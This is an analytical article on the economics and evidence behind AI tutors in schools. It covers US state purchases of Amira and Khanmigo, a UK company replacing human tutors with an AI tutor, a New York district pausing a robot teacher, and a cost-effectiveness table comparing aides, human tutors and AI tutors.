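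The plan may still replace people indirectly. GB News' *AI teachers set to be rolled out in British classrooms* reports that the leader of a head teachers' union regrets that ministers seem unwilling to revive a national programme of human tutoring. AI tutors add something if the alternative is no tutors, but if ministers would otherwise have paid for human tutors, AI replaces those tutors even though nobody loses a job.

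American states have moved faster and bought existing products. Most of the money described in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) went to Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud.

| State | Spending on AI tutors |
|---|---|
| New Mexico | About $2.7 million a year for Amira |
| Iowa | $3 million in 2024 for Amira in nearly 250 schools, then another $2.5 million |
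| North Dakota | $2.6 million federal grant for Amira |
| Louisiana | $3.6 million for Amira, and $1 million for other tools including Khanmigo |
| North Carolina | $500,000 for Khanmigo, cut from a proposed $10 million |

The evidence behind these purchases is weak. North Dakota relies on Amira's own figures, which show that pupils who used it more did better but include no comparison group. In Utah, at-risk pupils who used Amira outperformed similar pupils who did not, but only 249 of 8,036 at-risk pupils used it for the recommended time. Duval County in Florida wrote a more careful contract, agreeing to pay $100,000 for about 2,600 struggling readers, with half the money dependent on their progress. More than 1,200 met their goals for reading fluency, which satisfied the contract, but some of them would have done so anyway.

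These sums are far too small to have paid for replacing many school staff, or to have come from money saved by dismissing them. North Carolina's $500,000 is about 0.13% of what the state provided for aides in 2014–15.

### Posts lost to AI

At least one company has replaced human tutors with AI. Third Space Learning sold British schools online maths lessons with tutors in India and Sri Lanka, most of them graduates or students. It planned to replace them with an AI tutor called Skye in 200 schools from September 2025. Its chief executive, Tom Hooper, would not say how many tutors would lose their part-time work, but described them as "very understanding and supportive", according to Schools Week's *The companies launching AI tutors to ‘transform the attainment gap’*. In a comment beneath the article, a reader who claimed to have taught over 4,000 of the company's sessions disputed that description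 and complained that there had been no meaningful consultation or notice.

The company reported that pupils scored slightly higher after sessions with Skye than with a human. The comparison covers 2,600 sessions, but nothing indicates that pupils were randomly assigned to Skye, and they took the tests immediately after the sessions.

The experience of Admirals Academy in Norfolk shows why the change was attractive. The school had paid about £3,000 a year for around ten children to have human tutors. It now pays £5,000 for unlimited sessions for every child. The deputy head described the savings as "massive". The school spends more in total than before, but it pays less per child and buys more tutoring.

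There appears to be no documented case of a school cutting aides' posts because of AI. This is unsurprising, because the tools are new and much of an aide's work involves looking after children in person. Third Space's tutors were easier to replace because they taught online, worked part-time for an outside company and did nothing else for the school.

Fear of replacement has nevertheless affected what schools buy. In July 2026 the school district in the small city of Salamanca, New York, paused a plan to put a humanoid robot called Sally in high school technology classes. The robot cost nearly $60,000 and could move its arms but not walk. The teachers' union suggested that it was a first step towards replacing teachers, which the superintendent denied. ABC News' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026) also reports worries about pupils' data and the maker's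 links to a company that produces sex dolls, so jobs were only one cause of the protest. The state's education commissioner noticed that the district had told the state the robot would not teach, but had called it a "tutoring platform" in a presentation to its own board.

### What a gain of 0.1 SD costs

A licence for an AI tutor costs much less than a person, but it also tends to have a smaller effect, and pupils rarely use an AI tutor for long unless an adult organises it. The price should therefore include the adults' time. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a research brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, cites a study of 181,000 pupils with access to a maths program. Of these pupils, 41% never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use.

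The comparison below values an adult's time at about $30 an hour, roughly what an aide on the American median salary of $36,780 earns if she works 1,200 hours a year. The figure leaves out pensions, insurance and training.

- **Aide in ordinary classes:** One aide per 100 pupils costs $368 per pupil and raised reading in North Carolina by 0.009 SD. The Danish aides without a degree cost $1,200 per pupil and raised it by 0.13 SD.
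- **Human tutor:** The Stanford brief recommends 90 minutes a week in groups of no more than four. Over 30 weeks, that is 45 hours. In a group of three, each pupil accounts for 15 of the tutor's hours, or $450. The effect is 0.16 SD, the average that Kraft and colleagues found for large American programmes.
- **AI tutor:** A year of Khanmigo costs $15 per pupil. In the second year of the Tennessee trial, pupils practised for 10.8 hours and gained 0.08 SD. If an adult supervises six pupils at a time, each accounts for 1.8 hours of supervision, which adds $54.

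Dividing each cost by its effect gives the price of raising one pupil's score by 0.1 SD.

| Helper | Cost per pupil | Effect | Cost of 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide in ordinary classes, North Carolina | $368 | 0.009 SD | $4,100 |
| Aide in ordinary classes, Denmark | $1,200 | 0.13 SD | $920 |
| Human tutor, groups of three | $450 | 0.16 SD | $280 |
| AI tutor, licence only | $15 | 0.08 SD | $19 |
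| AI tutor with a supervising adult | $69 | 0.08 SD | $86 |

Supervision more than quadruples the cost of the AI tutor, but the AI tutor is still cheaper than a human tutor, and stays cheaper as long as it requires less than about seven hours of adult time per pupil a year. A school staffing a half-hour session every day for 36 weeks, with six pupils in the room, would need 15 hours per pupil. The AI tutor would then cost about $580 for a gain of 0.1 SD, twice as much as the human tutor. Khanmigo was good value in Tennessee partly because the district was already paying for the adults and the sessions.

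The figures are rough. Khanmigo was compared with other remedial help, whereas many tutored pupils were compared with classmates who got nothing extra, so the table probably understates the effect of AI practice on its own. But the margin of error for Khanmigo's effect over both years includes zero. The human tutor's price is estimated from an aide's wage, though it is in the same range as the £300 per pupil that Admirals Academy used to pay. The Queen Rania Foundation's *Teaching Assistant Interventions* gives an average effect of 0.35 SD for aides, with large variation between approaches. With an effect of that size, a gain of 0.1 SD would cost only about $130, but large programmes usually achieve less.

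The price per gain also can't be calculated when there is no gain. Duval County's contract works out at $38 per pupil, but the randomised trials of an AI reading tutor found no improvement in reading, even when a human helper joined the sessions. At Duval's price and Utah's level of use, a district would pay about $1,200 for each pupil who used the tutor for the recommended time, as much as a Danish school paid per pupil for an aide.

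Aides in ordinary classes look expensive here partly because reading scores measure so little of what they do. Some aides feed disabled children, which no software licence covers, and the Danish aides saved enough to cover their own cost by keeping pupils out of special classes. Even so, the first and third rows show that, for the same salary, tutoring in groups of three produces about fifteen times as much measured learning as general help did in North Carolina. A school could raise its scores a great deal by having its aides tutor, provided that it protects the time for tutoring. Many of the American schools that used their kindergarten aides as tutors failed to protect that time.
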